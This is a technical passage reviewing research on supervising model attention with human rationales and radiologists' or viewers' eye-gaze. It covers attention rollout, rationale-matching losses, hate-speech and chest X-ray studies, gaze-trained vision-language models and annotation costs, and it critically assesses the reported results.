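Researchers agree less about heads and layers. Some supervise every head in every layer, some a few heads in each layer, and some only the last layer, according to the review in Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *BERT, are you paying attention?* Their own experiments average the 12 heads of the last layer:

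$$a_j = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} A^{(12,h)}_{c,j}$$

where $c$ is the classification token. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) uses the same kind of average to train a search model that retrieves passages of evidence. Averaging hides differences between heads. A value of 0.375 for a word could mean that every head gives it 0.375, or that half of them give it 0.75 and the rest ignore it.

The last layer's weights also leave out the earlier layers, where tokens have already exchanged information. To approximate the whole path from input to output, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. Each layer adds its result to the vectors it received, through what is known as a residual connection. Rollout therefore mixes a layer's head-averaged matrix $\bar A$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for every token keeping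 its own information. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

In the first layer of a hypothetical two-layer network for the invented X-rays, the lung patch places 0.8 of its attention on the corner marker and 0.2 on itself, while the marker patch and the classification token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token places 0.9 on the lung and 0.1 on the marker. Rollout gives the lung 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the marker 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23, because by its calculation 40 percent of what the lung patch contains came from the marker.

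Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Across 2,000 sentences, the last layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with those changes, and rollout had one of 0.71. Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

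Rollout ignores everything in the network except attention and the residual connections, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as an approximation of how information spreads, not as a record of how the network's vectors change. Rollout also does not distinguish between classes, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so an X-ray has the same map for "pneumonia" as for "healthy". The choice of attention map may matter little for supervision. Herrewijnen and colleagues tried rollout and an average of the top three heads, and neither significantly changed their results.

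### Turning a rationale into a target

A rationale is usually a list of ones and zeros, whereas a row of attention weights sums to one. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, the text is "I hate this movie" and the annotator highlights "hate", which gives $r = (0, 1, 0, 0)$. One way to make a target is to divide the list by the number of highlighted words. Here that leaves the list unchanged, so the model must put all its attention on "hate" to match the target. Another way is to apply the softmax, the exponential formula that turns raw scores into attention weights, to get a target $e$. The exponential is 2.72 for the one and 1 for each of the three zeros, which add up to 5.72, so "hate" gets 2.72/5.72 = 0.475 and each other word gets 1/5.72 = 0.175. This target leaves more than half of the attention on words that the annotator did not highlight.

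The softmax target becomes very weak in long texts, because a highlighted word gets at most 2.72 times the value of any other word. Herrewijnen and colleagues used film reviews that average 489 tokens, 33 of them in the rationale. With these averages, the target puts only 16 percent of the attention on the rationale. Dividing the ones and zeros by a number below 1, called a temperature, sharpens the target. At a temperature of 0.2, "hate" would get 0.98 of the attention in the short example.

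### The losses and their scale

Suppose BERT's attention on the four words is $a = (0.125, 0.375, 0.25, 0.25)$. The table applies five losses to these weights. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) and Herrewijnen and colleagues both discuss four of them, and only Herrewijnen and colleagues use the fifth, attention mass. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of tokens and $a_{\max}$ is the largest weight on any word outside the rationale. The last column gives the λ that would raise each loss to 0.69, the cross-entropy of a two-class classifier that gives each class a probability of one half.

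| Loss | Formula | Value | λ to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | $\frac1n\sum_j (a_j-e_j)^2$ | 0.006 | 116 |
| Mean absolute error | $\frac1n\sum_j \lvert a_j-e_j\rvert$ | 0.075 | 9 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $\sum_j e_j\log(e_j/a_j)$ | 0.047 | 15 |
| Attention mass | $\sum_{r_j=0} a_j$ | 0.625 | 1.1 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{r_j=1}\min(a_j/a_{\max}-1,\,0)^2$ | 0 | none |

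Squared error gives extra weight to the largest gap, here the one at "hate", while absolute error counts each gap in proportion to its size. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two lists as probability distributions and grows very large if the model gives almost no attention to a word with a sizeable target. Attention mass adds up the attention outside the rationale, regardless of how the rest is divided among the highlighted words.

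Order loss only requires every highlighted word to have a higher attention weight than every other word. It is zero here because "hate" already has the highest weight. If "hate" had a weight of 0.2, the loss would be (0.2/0.25 − 1)² = 0.04. Joshi and colleagues consider order loss especially useful when annotators have highlighted some words by mistake.

*X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate speech in several languages, uses cross-entropy for the attention as well as the labels. On the example sentence, the attention loss is −log 0.375 = 0.98. For any fixed target that sums to one, cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient.

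Several studies set λ to 1, at which squared error would make up less than 1 percent of the total loss in the example. The last column is only a rough guide, because the optimiser follows the gradients of the losses, not their totals. Definitions of the losses also vary. Joshi and colleagues divide the divergence by the number of tokens, which would reduce it here from 0.047 to 0.012 and raise the matching λ from 15 to 60.

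The scale of the loss also depends on the dataset. For an untrained BERT, Herrewijnen and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.0007 on hate-speech posts averaging 27 tokens and 0.0000008 on the film reviews. Scaling these errors up to 0.69 would take a λ of about 1,000 for the posts and more than 800,000 for the reviews. The divergence was nearly the same on both, at 0.085 and 0.084, so this loss is easier to move from one dataset to another.

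Even after scaling the losses to the same starting size, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best λ varied widely with the number of training examples. For squared error on the reviews, it was 61.4 with 100 examples, 8.6 with 200, 0.34 with 500 and 0.10 with all 1,472. For the divergence, the values were 7.6, 1.0, 0.28 and 11.2. Each search had only 20 trials and also varied the learning rate, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. No loss was best overall, although order loss did badly with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, which failed to converge on the film reviews.

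### Supervised Rational Attention

Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) applies such a loss to hate-speech detection. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained just one attention head, head 7 of layer 8, to match the rationales. The work appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Its objective is

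$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_j (a_j-r_j)^2$$

with λ set to 10. The penalty applies only to posts that annotators labelled offensive or hateful and for which they gave a rationale.

SRA uses the ones and zeros directly as the target. On the example sentence, this gives a squared error of 0.133, about 22 times the value with the softmax target, so a λ that suits one target may not suit the other. Attention weights sum to 1, so when the rationale has several words, their weights cannot all reach 1, and the loss is lowest when those words share the attention equally.

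Eilertsen and colleagues trained models on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 English posts that annotators labelled normal, offensive or hateful, and on HateBRXplain, 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments with two labels. They built the target by majority vote where several annotators had marked individual words. The table shows the English results. Plain BERT learned from labels alone, while masked rationale prediction first trained BERT to fill in hidden parts of the rationales, then to classify posts.

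| Measure | Plain BERT | Masked rationale prediction | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with rationales (IoU F1) | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.539 |
| Word-by-word match (token F1) | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.651 |
| Ranking of words (AUPRC) | 0.778 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.067 | −0.013 |
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
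| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.682 |

The top three rows measure plausibility. IoU F1 counts an explanation as a match when the words it shares with the human rationale make up more than half of all the words in either. SRA scored about four times as high as plain BERT on this measure. The "2.4×" improvement in the abstract compares SRA with an older recurrent network that scored 0.222. About 94 percent of the words SRA selected were in the rationales, but it selected only 58 percent of the rationale words. On AUPRC, which scores the whole ranking of words without a cut-off, SRA did slightly worse than plain BERT.

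Faithfulness did not clearly improve. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the words it attended to most are deleted, was lower with SRA than with plain BERT. Sufficiency, the drop when only those words remain, was negative with SRA, meaning that the model became slightly more confident without the rest of the post.

The Portuguese results raise a further doubt about faithfulness. SRA reached an IoU F1 of 0.716, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME explanations of a Portuguese BERT trained without attention supervision. The comparison is rough because the models were trained separately, but it suggests that LIME can find words that influence a model's prediction more than those highlighted by SRA's attention.

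Classification barely changed. Macro F1, which averages performance over the classes, was 0.008 higher on the English posts than with plain BERT, with a standard deviation of 0.010 over five runs. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 100, IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, and even a λ of 0.05 raised it to 0.397. Macro F1 moved between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend.

The choice of supervised head also made little difference. IoU F1 was between 0.528 and 0.551 for all 12 heads in layer 8. Almost any head can apparently learn to reproduce the rationales, and the other 143 can still use any evidence. This fits later findings that a model can satisfy an attention loss without changing what it relies on.

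One fairness measure tests whether a model still recognises toxic posts when they mention an identity group. The score rose from 0.757 for the published BERT baseline to 0.835 with SRA, but Eilertsen and colleagues' own BERT reached 0.817 with λ at zero. Most of this gain therefore came from something other than the rationales.

Disagreement among annotators limits how precise the target can be. Muscato and colleagues found that two annotators' highlights overlapped on average by only 0.35 in the English data and 0.67 in the Portuguese. When they trained SRA on every word that any annotator had marked, IoU F1 fell to 0.484 on the English posts and 0.321 on the Portuguese comments. Soft targets, which keep the degree of agreement on each word, gave 0.530 and 0.429 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the majority-vote version in all four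 cases.

The labels are also open to dispute. SRA's predictions differed from the annotators' labels on 597 of the 1,922 English test posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels questionable. Leaving out the 335 posts raised accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814. But removing only posts that a model got wrong raises its accuracy whether or not the labels are faulty.

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the moral content of the same Portuguese comments. Experts highlighted the words that expressed, for example, harm or betrayal, and the loss trained the last layer's attention to match. IoU F1 rose by 0.074, macro F1 by 0.008 and accuracy by 0.0004. As with the original SRA, the attention changed much more than the classifications. Even when classification improves, the rationales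 may not be the reason, since Herrewijnen and colleagues often saw similar gains with randomly chosen words.

### Masking patches with a radiologist's gaze

Researchers have also used expert attention to control which parts of a medical image enter a transformer. In *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) recorded where radiologists looked and blanked out the other image patches. Their eye-gaze-guided vision transformer (EG-ViT) has no alignment loss, unlike the vision transformer that Knights tuned on free-viewing fixations.

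They first kept only the fixations from each gaze trace and blurred them into a heatmap. They then shrank the heatmap to the 14-by-14 grid of patches and kept the 49 patches with the most gaze, a quarter of the image. If $z_i$ is the initial vector of patch $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 for a kept patch and 0 for the rest, the first layer receives $m_i z_i$. Just before the last layer, a residual connection brings back the initial vectors of all the patches:

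$$\hat z_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } m_i = 0\\ \tilde z_i + z_i & \text{if } m_i = 1\end{cases}$$

where $\tilde z_i$ is what the earlier layers have computed for patch $i$. The connection lets the last layer relate the patches the radiologist studied to the rest of the image. It also gives a corner marker a way back in. The earlier layers cannot process the marker, but the last layer can still attend to its initial vector, and a bright piece of metal may be easy to recognise even there.

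Ma and colleagues tested EG-ViT on two small datasets. INbreast has 410 mammograms, and the task was to classify cropped regions as normal, benign or malignant. One radiologist with ten years' experience supplied the gaze data. They also used 1,170 chest X-rays from SIIM-ACR, 268 of them showing a collapsed lung, with gaze data from three radiologists. ViT-S is the same size as EG-ViT but does not use gaze, ViT-B is about four times larger, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network.

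| Model | INbreast accuracy (%) | INbreast AUC | SIIM-ACR accuracy (%) | SIIM-ACR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6 | 0.946 | 69.2 | 0.693 |
| ViT-S | 83.1 | 0.854 | 81.2 | 0.745 |
| ViT-B | 88.0 | 0.909 | 86.0 | 0.867 |
| EG-ViT | 92.8 | 0.942 | 85.6 | 0.741 |
| EG-ViT, single square of patches | 79.5 | 0.889 | 84.0 | 0.659 |

On INbreast, gaze improved accuracy considerably over ViT-S. The test set had only about 83 crops, and the accuracies correspond to 77 correct answers for EG-ViT, 69 for ViT-S and 76 for ResNet-50, so EG-ViT beat an ordinary convolutional network by one crop. On SIIM-ACR, gaze raised accuracy by 4.4 points over ViT-S but did not improve AUC, and ViT-B did better than EG-ViT on both measures. For comparison, always answering "no collapsed lung" would be right for about 77 percent of those X-rays.

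The shape of the mask greatly affected accuracy. The bottom row of the table shows a version that kept a single 7-by-7 square around the point with the most gaze. It used the same recordings and the same number of patches, but on INbreast it was less accurate than ViT-S, which used no gaze data. Ma and colleagues suggest that a square misses evidence when a radiologist's gaze is widely spread.

The gaze may also have given EG-ViT an unfair advantage. The mask is part of the network's input, and Ma and colleagues describe no way of running it without one. If they masked the test images too, EG-ViT had a hint that the other networks lacked about where a radiologist had seen something suspicious. A hospital would also need a radiologist to look at every new image before the network could classify it. The successor, *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2024), replaces recorded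 gaze with saliency maps.

The evidence that EG-ViT corrected shortcuts comes mainly from its heatmaps. Ma and colleagues inspected Grad-CAM maps for all 410 mammograms and judged 264 of them significantly better than those of the ordinary transformer. Of these, 151 had moved away from irrelevant areas such as the edge of the background, and 113 highlighted the relevant tissue more strongly. The team did not test the network on images from another hospital or on images with the suspected shortcut removed.

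## Training vision-language models on human eye movements

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, such as a description of a video or a report on an X-ray. Researchers have trained these models on recorded gaze in two ways. Some combine the fixations into a map and train the model's attention to match it, a method also used with rationales. Others keep the fixations in order, as a sequence of places to inspect. A map can show that a radiologist looked at both lungs, but not that they went back to the left lung after noticing something in the right. Both approaches use gaze only in training, so the finished model needs just the image and an instruction.

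### Pooled gaze in everyday video

Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, used pooled gaze maps to train models on video from head-mounted cameras. The video came from Ego4D, a large collection of such recordings, and included about 33 hours with gaze data from 80 people. The wearers were doing ordinary things like making coffee, so these are not expert maps. The models learned either to describe what the wearer was doing or to predict the next two seconds from the previous five. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions used as correct answers.

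Each target map pools the gaze from 200 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation. The head can move during that time, so Pani and Yang estimated how each pixel had shifted between frames and moved the earlier gaze points to match. They dropped points from frames where the view had changed too much. After blurring the remaining points, they added up the gaze in each image patch to get a share $h_i$ and compared it with the model's attention $a_i$ on that patch:

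$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_i a_i \log\frac{a_i}{h_i}$$

Like the rationale loss, this loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but with the human and model maps in the opposite order. Suppose the wearer's gaze map assigns 0.49 to each of two patches and 0.02 to a third. A model that puts all its attention on one of the two viewed patches has a loss of log(1/0.49) = 0.71, while one that puts it all on the third patch has a loss of log(1/0.02) = 3.91. The loss therefore mainly penalizes attention where the wearer hardly looked, and only lightly penalizes ignoring part of what the wearer viewed.

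Pani and Yang added this loss to five vision-language models. They scored each output by how close its meaning was to GPT-4V's description, with 1 as a perfect match. Scores rose by 0.089 to 0.105 for predictions and by 0.049 to 0.069 for descriptions of the current activity. The share of a model's ten most-attended patches that fell within the human gaze map also rose, from 42 to 68 percent. On EGTEA Gaze+, a set of cooking videos that the models had not trained on, scores rose less, by about 0.05 to 0.09 for predictions and 0.03 to 0.06 for descriptions.

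The gaze loss may also reduce invented details. A reviewer who did not know which model wrote each output found that 41 of 200 outputs from the ordinary model mentioned objects or actions that were not in the video, compared with 28 of 200 from the gaze-trained model. The samples are small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

The table shows how different versions of one model, OpenFlamingo, scored on prediction.

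| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.653 |
| Two extra attention layers, no gaze | 0.670 |
| Full new design with λ at zero | 0.632 |
| Gaze drawn onto the images | 0.687 |
| Gaze coordinates supplied as text | 0.702 |
| Gaze loss, one gaze point per frame | 0.651 |
| Gaze loss, pooled, no check for changed views | 0.730 |
| Gaze loss, pooled, with the check | 0.751 |

The gaze loss seems to matter, since the extra layers account for little of the improvement and the new design does worse than the ordinary model when λ is zero. But the loss did not help when the target used one gaze point instead of several. This is surprising, because points recorded within 200 milliseconds should mostly lie close together. Pani and Yang suggest that a single point may come from a rapid jump between fixations, and that forcing attention onto a small spot can do harm. Enlarging the spot raised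 the score, but only from 0.621 to the 0.651 in the table.

None of these versions used gaze from the wrong frames, so it is unclear whether the gaze had to match the scene. A map that favours the middle of the frame might work too, as a central blob did for synthetic faces. Approximate maps can help. When Pani and Yang replaced recorded gaze with the output of a gaze-prediction model, average precision at anticipating which object the wearer would handle next rose from 22.1 to 25.0 percent.

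### Pooled gaze on chest X-rays

Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *EYES ON THE IMAGE*, applied a pooled gaze loss to radiologists' fixations. They trained a vision transformer to detect eight conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, using 2,877 chest X-rays from MIMIC-Eye. Besides the images and labels, training used boxes around parts of the chest, transcripts of the radiologists' dictation, and their fixations. At test time the model received only the image.

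The gaze loss is the sum of four measures of disagreement between the model's map and the radiologist's: squared error, Kullback–Leibler divergence, one minus the correlation, and the distance between the maps' centres of mass. It gives more weight to recordings with many good-quality fixations, and its influence grows during training. Riju and colleagues added the training signals one at a time.

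| Training signals | AUC | F1 | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, labels and boxes | 0.821 | 0.579 | 0.198 |
| Transcripts added | 0.822 | 0.621 | 0.225 |
| Fixations added as an input | 0.834 | 0.629 | 0.265 |
| Gaze loss added | 0.857 | 0.656 | 0.306 |

According to the paper's abstract, fixations raised AUC by 4.4 percent and F1 by 13.3 percent. Those figures compare the bottom row with the top row, which lacks both gaze and transcripts. Against the model with transcripts but no gaze, AUC is 4.3 percent higher and F1 only 5.6 percent higher. Even this comparison is not exact, because the model with the gaze loss trained for 40 passes through the data and the baseline for 35. Transcripts alone also raised the correlation with gaze, so a model's attention map can move closer to a radiologist's without gaze training.

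Riju and colleagues then had large language models turn the classifier's predictions into reports. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an F1 score for the diseases mentioned rose from 0.045 without fixations to 0.528 with the gaze loss. The score of 0.045 was probably due to a fault elsewhere in the system, since five other language models scored between 0.394 and 0.478 without fixations. The gaze loss raised the score by 0.05 to 0.12 for four of these models but lowered it from 0.394 to 0.213 for the fifth, GPT-OSS.

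For fluid in the lungs, the paper reports a precision of 0.49, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.86. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because F1 is an average of precision and recall and must lie between them. The experiments suggest a modest benefit from the gaze loss, but without a version trained on shuffled fixations, they do not establish that the benefit came from where the radiologists looked.

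### Learning the order in which radiologists look

GazeX, a two-billion-parameter chest X-ray model, learns from the sequence of radiologists' fixations. Lee, Jing and colleagues (*Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, 2026) built it on Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model. The gaze data came from REFLACX, a set of 3,032 recordings in which five radiologists dictated their findings while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Lee and colleagues trained on 2,442 of these recordings and kept the rest for testing.

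The radiologists' dictation links their gaze to particular findings. For each abnormality a radiologist mentioned, Lee and colleagues took the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds and grouped nearby ones into clusters, each with a centre and a bounding box. They then made a short video by overlaying the clusters on the X-ray, one per frame, with a final frame showing all of them. The dataset has more than 30,000 of these key frames.

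GazeX trains on three tasks before any fine-tuning:

- Given a finding in words, it predicts the centre and box of each gaze cluster.
- It learns to associate the videos with individual findings and with whole reports.
- It receives the frames of a video in shuffled order and restores the original order.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned GazeX for other tasks. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with reports, it scored 0.427 on BLEU-1, a measure of how many of its words match the radiologist's report. Its F1 score for the diseases mentioned was 0.460. On a set of 780,014 questions and answers about X-rays, its overall accuracy of 65.1 percent was the highest of the models compared, although some were many times larger. It could also draw a box around a finding described in words. Its boxes overlapped with the radiologists' boxes 42 percent more, on average, than those of ChEX,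 which was built to locate findings on chest X-rays, and BioViL, which was trained to match X-rays with text.

Lee and colleagues did not test the same model without gaze training on these three tasks. The rival models differ in size, data and design, any of which could explain the differences in score. When the team removed the gaze tasks one at a time, performance fell each time, most of all without the video or ordering task. But removing a task also removes training in connecting X-rays with a radiologist's words. The results show that a small model with gaze training can compete with larger ones, but not how much the gaze contributes. A fair test would keep the same images, findings and training tasks but use gaze recorded on other patients' X-rays.

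In a narrower comparison, Lee and colleagues gave the correct findings to GazeX and to a Qwen2-VL model without the full gaze training, then asked both to locate the radiologists' gaze clusters. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.629 horizontally and 0.626 vertically for GazeX, against 0.437 and 0.370 for Qwen2-VL. The Qwen2-VL baseline had also trained on boxes from the gaze clusters, so the gap measures what the other gaze tasks added. A model could also do fairly well on this test without using the image, because a finding such as "left basilar opacity" already gives the location.

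GazeX also missed fewer findings than the Qwen2-VL baseline when Lee and colleagues compared both with the majority view of the radiologists. This result is more relevant to diagnosis, but it covers only X-rays that several radiologists had read. *GAZE2REPORT*, another system for writing radiology reports, includes a baseline that does not use gaze. The system also learns to predict sequences of fixations, so it can run without a gaze recording.

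The order of a radiologist's fixations is an imprecise target. On 41 X-rays that all five radiologists had read, the correlation between two radiologists' gaze paths averaged 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. They agreed more closely on which regions mattered, and all five spent the most time looking at the lungs and heart.

### Turning gaze into written reasoning

The Gaze-Guided Reasoner (GGR) gives the best evidence on whether gaze improves a vision-language model, because its developers trained versions with real gaze data, shuffled gaze data and none. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 58 people solving visual problems. The 7,109 trials consisted of 2,312 questions about charts, 2,652 counting problems and 2,145 searches for something in a detailed picture. Participants could zoom in and place markers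 on objects they had already counted. They were not specialists, but they had a task to solve, unlike people freely viewing photographs.

A list of fixations does not show why someone looked at each place. Sarch and colleagues therefore gave a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, the image, the question and the list, but not the correct answer, and had it write 25 candidate solutions for each trial. Each step in a solution pairs a statement with the coordinates of its evidence, as in "the blue line peaks here (412, 230)". A filter then removed solutions with wrong answers, contradictions or excessive repetition.

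The instructions for the flexible version describe the fixations as a "soft spatial prior", meaning a hint about where useful evidence may be. The annotation model could ignore fixations, add places where nobody had looked, and trust the image if the two disagreed. Sarch and colleagues compared this with five alternatives:

- No gaze: the annotation model saw only the image and question.
- Selected fixations: it could leave out fixations but not add other places.
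- Every fixation: it had to write a step for each one.
- Shuffled fixations: it had to write a step for each fixation on a list from another trial.
- Raw gaze: the training text combined the coordinates with what participants said aloud, without an annotation model.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 6,411 of the trials to write such solutions from the image and question alone. After that, they trained it for 400 steps with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This stage used more than 117,000 other problems and no gaze data. 95 percent of the reward depended on the answer and 5 percent on the correct format, which included at least one valid coordinate.

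To measure gaze alignment, Sarch and colleagues blurred the points in a model's solution into a density $q$ and compared it with $u$, a density that is equal everywhere in the image. For $N$ human fixations at positions $h_j$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q(h_j)}{u}.$$

A score of 0 means the model's points predict human fixations no better than an even spread. At 1 bit per fixation, the density at a typical human fixation is twice that of the even spread, and at 2 bits it is four times that. The measure ignores the order of fixations. When Sarch and colleagues used half of a person's fixations to predict the other half, the score was 1.97.

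The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six benchmarks, and gaze alignment in bits per fixation. Before any of this training, the model scored 55.5 percent and 0.46 bits.

| Training solutions | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Gaze alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze as a flexible guide | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
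| Selected fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Shuffled fixations | 55.8 | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Raw gaze | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |

### What the gaze added

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the annotation model's written solutions. Fine-tuning on solutions written without gaze data raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and using gaze as a flexible guide added 1.1 more. After reinforcement learning, the two versions were equally accurate.

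The shuffled fixations in the table are a control for the version that copies every fixation. Sarch and colleagues also shuffled the fixations for the flexible guide, which gave 63.4 percent accuracy and 0.68 bits after fine-tuning. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher with real gaze than with gaze from the wrong trial, which suggests that the content of the gaze helped a little. Alignment was almost the same with shuffled gaze as with no gaze, presumably because the annotation model ignored fixations that did not fit the picture.

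These small differences might not hold if Sarch and colleagues repeated the training. The standard errors on accuracy, about 0.2 points, reflect only the variation across three benchmark runs of each finished model.

The difference in gaze alignment lasted longer. After reinforcement learning, alignment was 1.15 bits with the flexible guide and 0.99 bits without gaze, or about 2.2 and 2.0 times the density of an even spread. However, the no-gaze model had started at 0.71 bits, so practice at answering questions moved its points closer to human fixations without any human data. Its final alignment was better than that of the flexible-guide model after fine-tuning. People and models may converge partly because the questions require the same evidence.

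Gaze also improved visual grounding, which is how well the statements in a solution match the places they point to. Sarch and colleagues gave the models the same 1,500 questions and had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, check one randomly chosen point and its statement in each solution. After reinforcement learning, the image supported the statement and the point was on or near the right object in 74.9 percent of cases with the flexible guide, versus 70.5 percent without gaze. After fine-tuning alone, the figures were 63.3 and 58.7 percent. Two people checked 100 of the outputs and agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on 84 and 86 percent.

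A 4.4-point gain in grounding could be useful to someone who has to check the model's work, even with no gain in accuracy. But gaze may not have caused the gain, because the instructions for the flexible guide also told the annotation model more firmly to take every coordinate from the image itself. Testing grounding with shuffled gaze would help separate the two effects, but Sarch and colleagues tested it only with real gaze and with no gaze.

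The models' written reasoning also changed. Compared with the original model, the flexible-guide model broke the task into steps more often (by 18.7 percentage points) and checked an answer it had already reached less often (by 6.6 points). The no-gaze model broke the task into steps less often (by 4.1 points) and checked an answer it had already reached more often (by 25.7 points). These figures describe what the models wrote, which may differ from how they reached their answers.

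### Why copying every fixation hurts

Accuracy after fine-tuning was 55.9 percent when the solutions had to include a step for every fixation, compared with 62.8 percent when they used selected fixations. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the flexible guide because the annotation model followed the same three-stage procedure for both sets of solutions, whereas it wrote the flexible-guide solutions in a single stage. The pattern also held for two other models. Gemma 3 4B scored 36.6 percent with every fixation, 41.4 percent with selected fixations and 43.6 percent with the flexible guide. MiMo-VL-7B scored 55.4, 60.0 and 62.0 percent, respectively.

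Sarch and colleagues suggest that many fixations compensate for human limits that models do not share. People see fine detail only near the centre of their vision, so they must move their eyes to read a label or inspect a face. They also look back at things instead of remembering them. Someone comparing two lines on a chart may check the legend, follow one line, then return to the legend because they have forgotten which colour is which. A vision-language model receives the whole image at once and can refer back to everything it has written, so a second visit to the legend adds a step but no information.

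The models' reasoning fits this explanation. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on every fixation went back over earlier observations more often than the original model, by 54.8 percentage points, and its reasoning often became confused or stuck in loops. Compared with training without gaze, copying every fixation lowered accuracy after fine-tuning by 14.6 points on counting, 5.8 on charts and 4.6 on search. Repetition is especially risky in counting because the model can easily count the same object twice.

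Shuffled fixations led to almost the same accuracy as real ones, which complicates the explanation. This suggests that the harm came largely from having to write about every point on a long list, whether or not the points suited the picture. The result is still compatible with the account based on human memory, because shuffled lists contain as many points and return visits as real ones. Removing only the return visits from real gaze would test that account more directly.

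Copying the order of fixations may be no more useful than copying all of them. Sarch and colleagues scored how well the order of places in a solution matched the order in which a person looked at them, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. Even two halves of the same person's fixations scored only 0.19 when compared with each other.

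## What expert annotation costs and how to need less of it

Masks, rationales and gaze recordings all take a person's time, and in medicine that person is usually a specialist. Published times range from a few seconds to draw a box around an everyday object to half an hour to mark the evidence in a medical article. Developers can reduce this time by annotating only some of the training examples or by having another model produce the annotations. Both approaches have worked in experiments, although the models have mostly annotated things that anyone could recognise, such as birds.

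### Time per item

Bounding boxes are quick to draw. *BAOD* (2019), a paper about training object detectors on a fixed budget, gives a median of 25.5 seconds per box with the method used for ImageNet, plus 9.0 and 7.8 seconds for two quality checks. Extreme clicking, in which annotators click only on an object's outermost points, takes 7 seconds. The paper allows 1.6 seconds for an image-level label, which only names what the picture contains. These times are for everyday objects, and finding the edge of a faint patch of pneumonia presumably takes longer.

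Highlighting words is slower because the annotator has to read the text. Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowd workers on the same 200 sentences from film reviews. On average, deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative took 141 seconds, highlighting the words that supported a known label took 110, and doing both took 263. These times are long for single sentences and may include pauses, so the ratios between them are probably more reliable than the times themselves.

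Marking all the evidence in a document takes much longer. *ERASER* (2019) is a collection of text datasets with rationales. Its annotators needed 5 minutes for a film review from Zaidan and Eisner's early rationale dataset (2008) and 21 minutes for a passage of 800 to 1,500 tokens. Medical professionals took 31 minutes and cost $13 per medical article.

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das and colleagues measured attention by showing people a blurred photograph and a question, then recording which regions they sharpened with a mouse. This needs no special equipment, so crowd workers could produce 58,475 maps for training and 1,374 for validation. However, *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) points out that the maps become noisy when people sharpen irrelevant regions. Regions that people sharpened just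 to see what was there stay in the map. Maps may also leave out useful evidence, because payment per task encouraged people to work fast and sharpen as little as possible.

### Eye tracking during normal work

Radiologists look at X-rays anyway, so recording their gaze could in principle provide attention maps with almost no extra time. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, came fairly close to this by putting a small eye tracker on a radiologist's usual desk and recording 1,083 readings in 38 sessions over two months. The dataset, EGD-CXR, also includes the radiologist's dictation.

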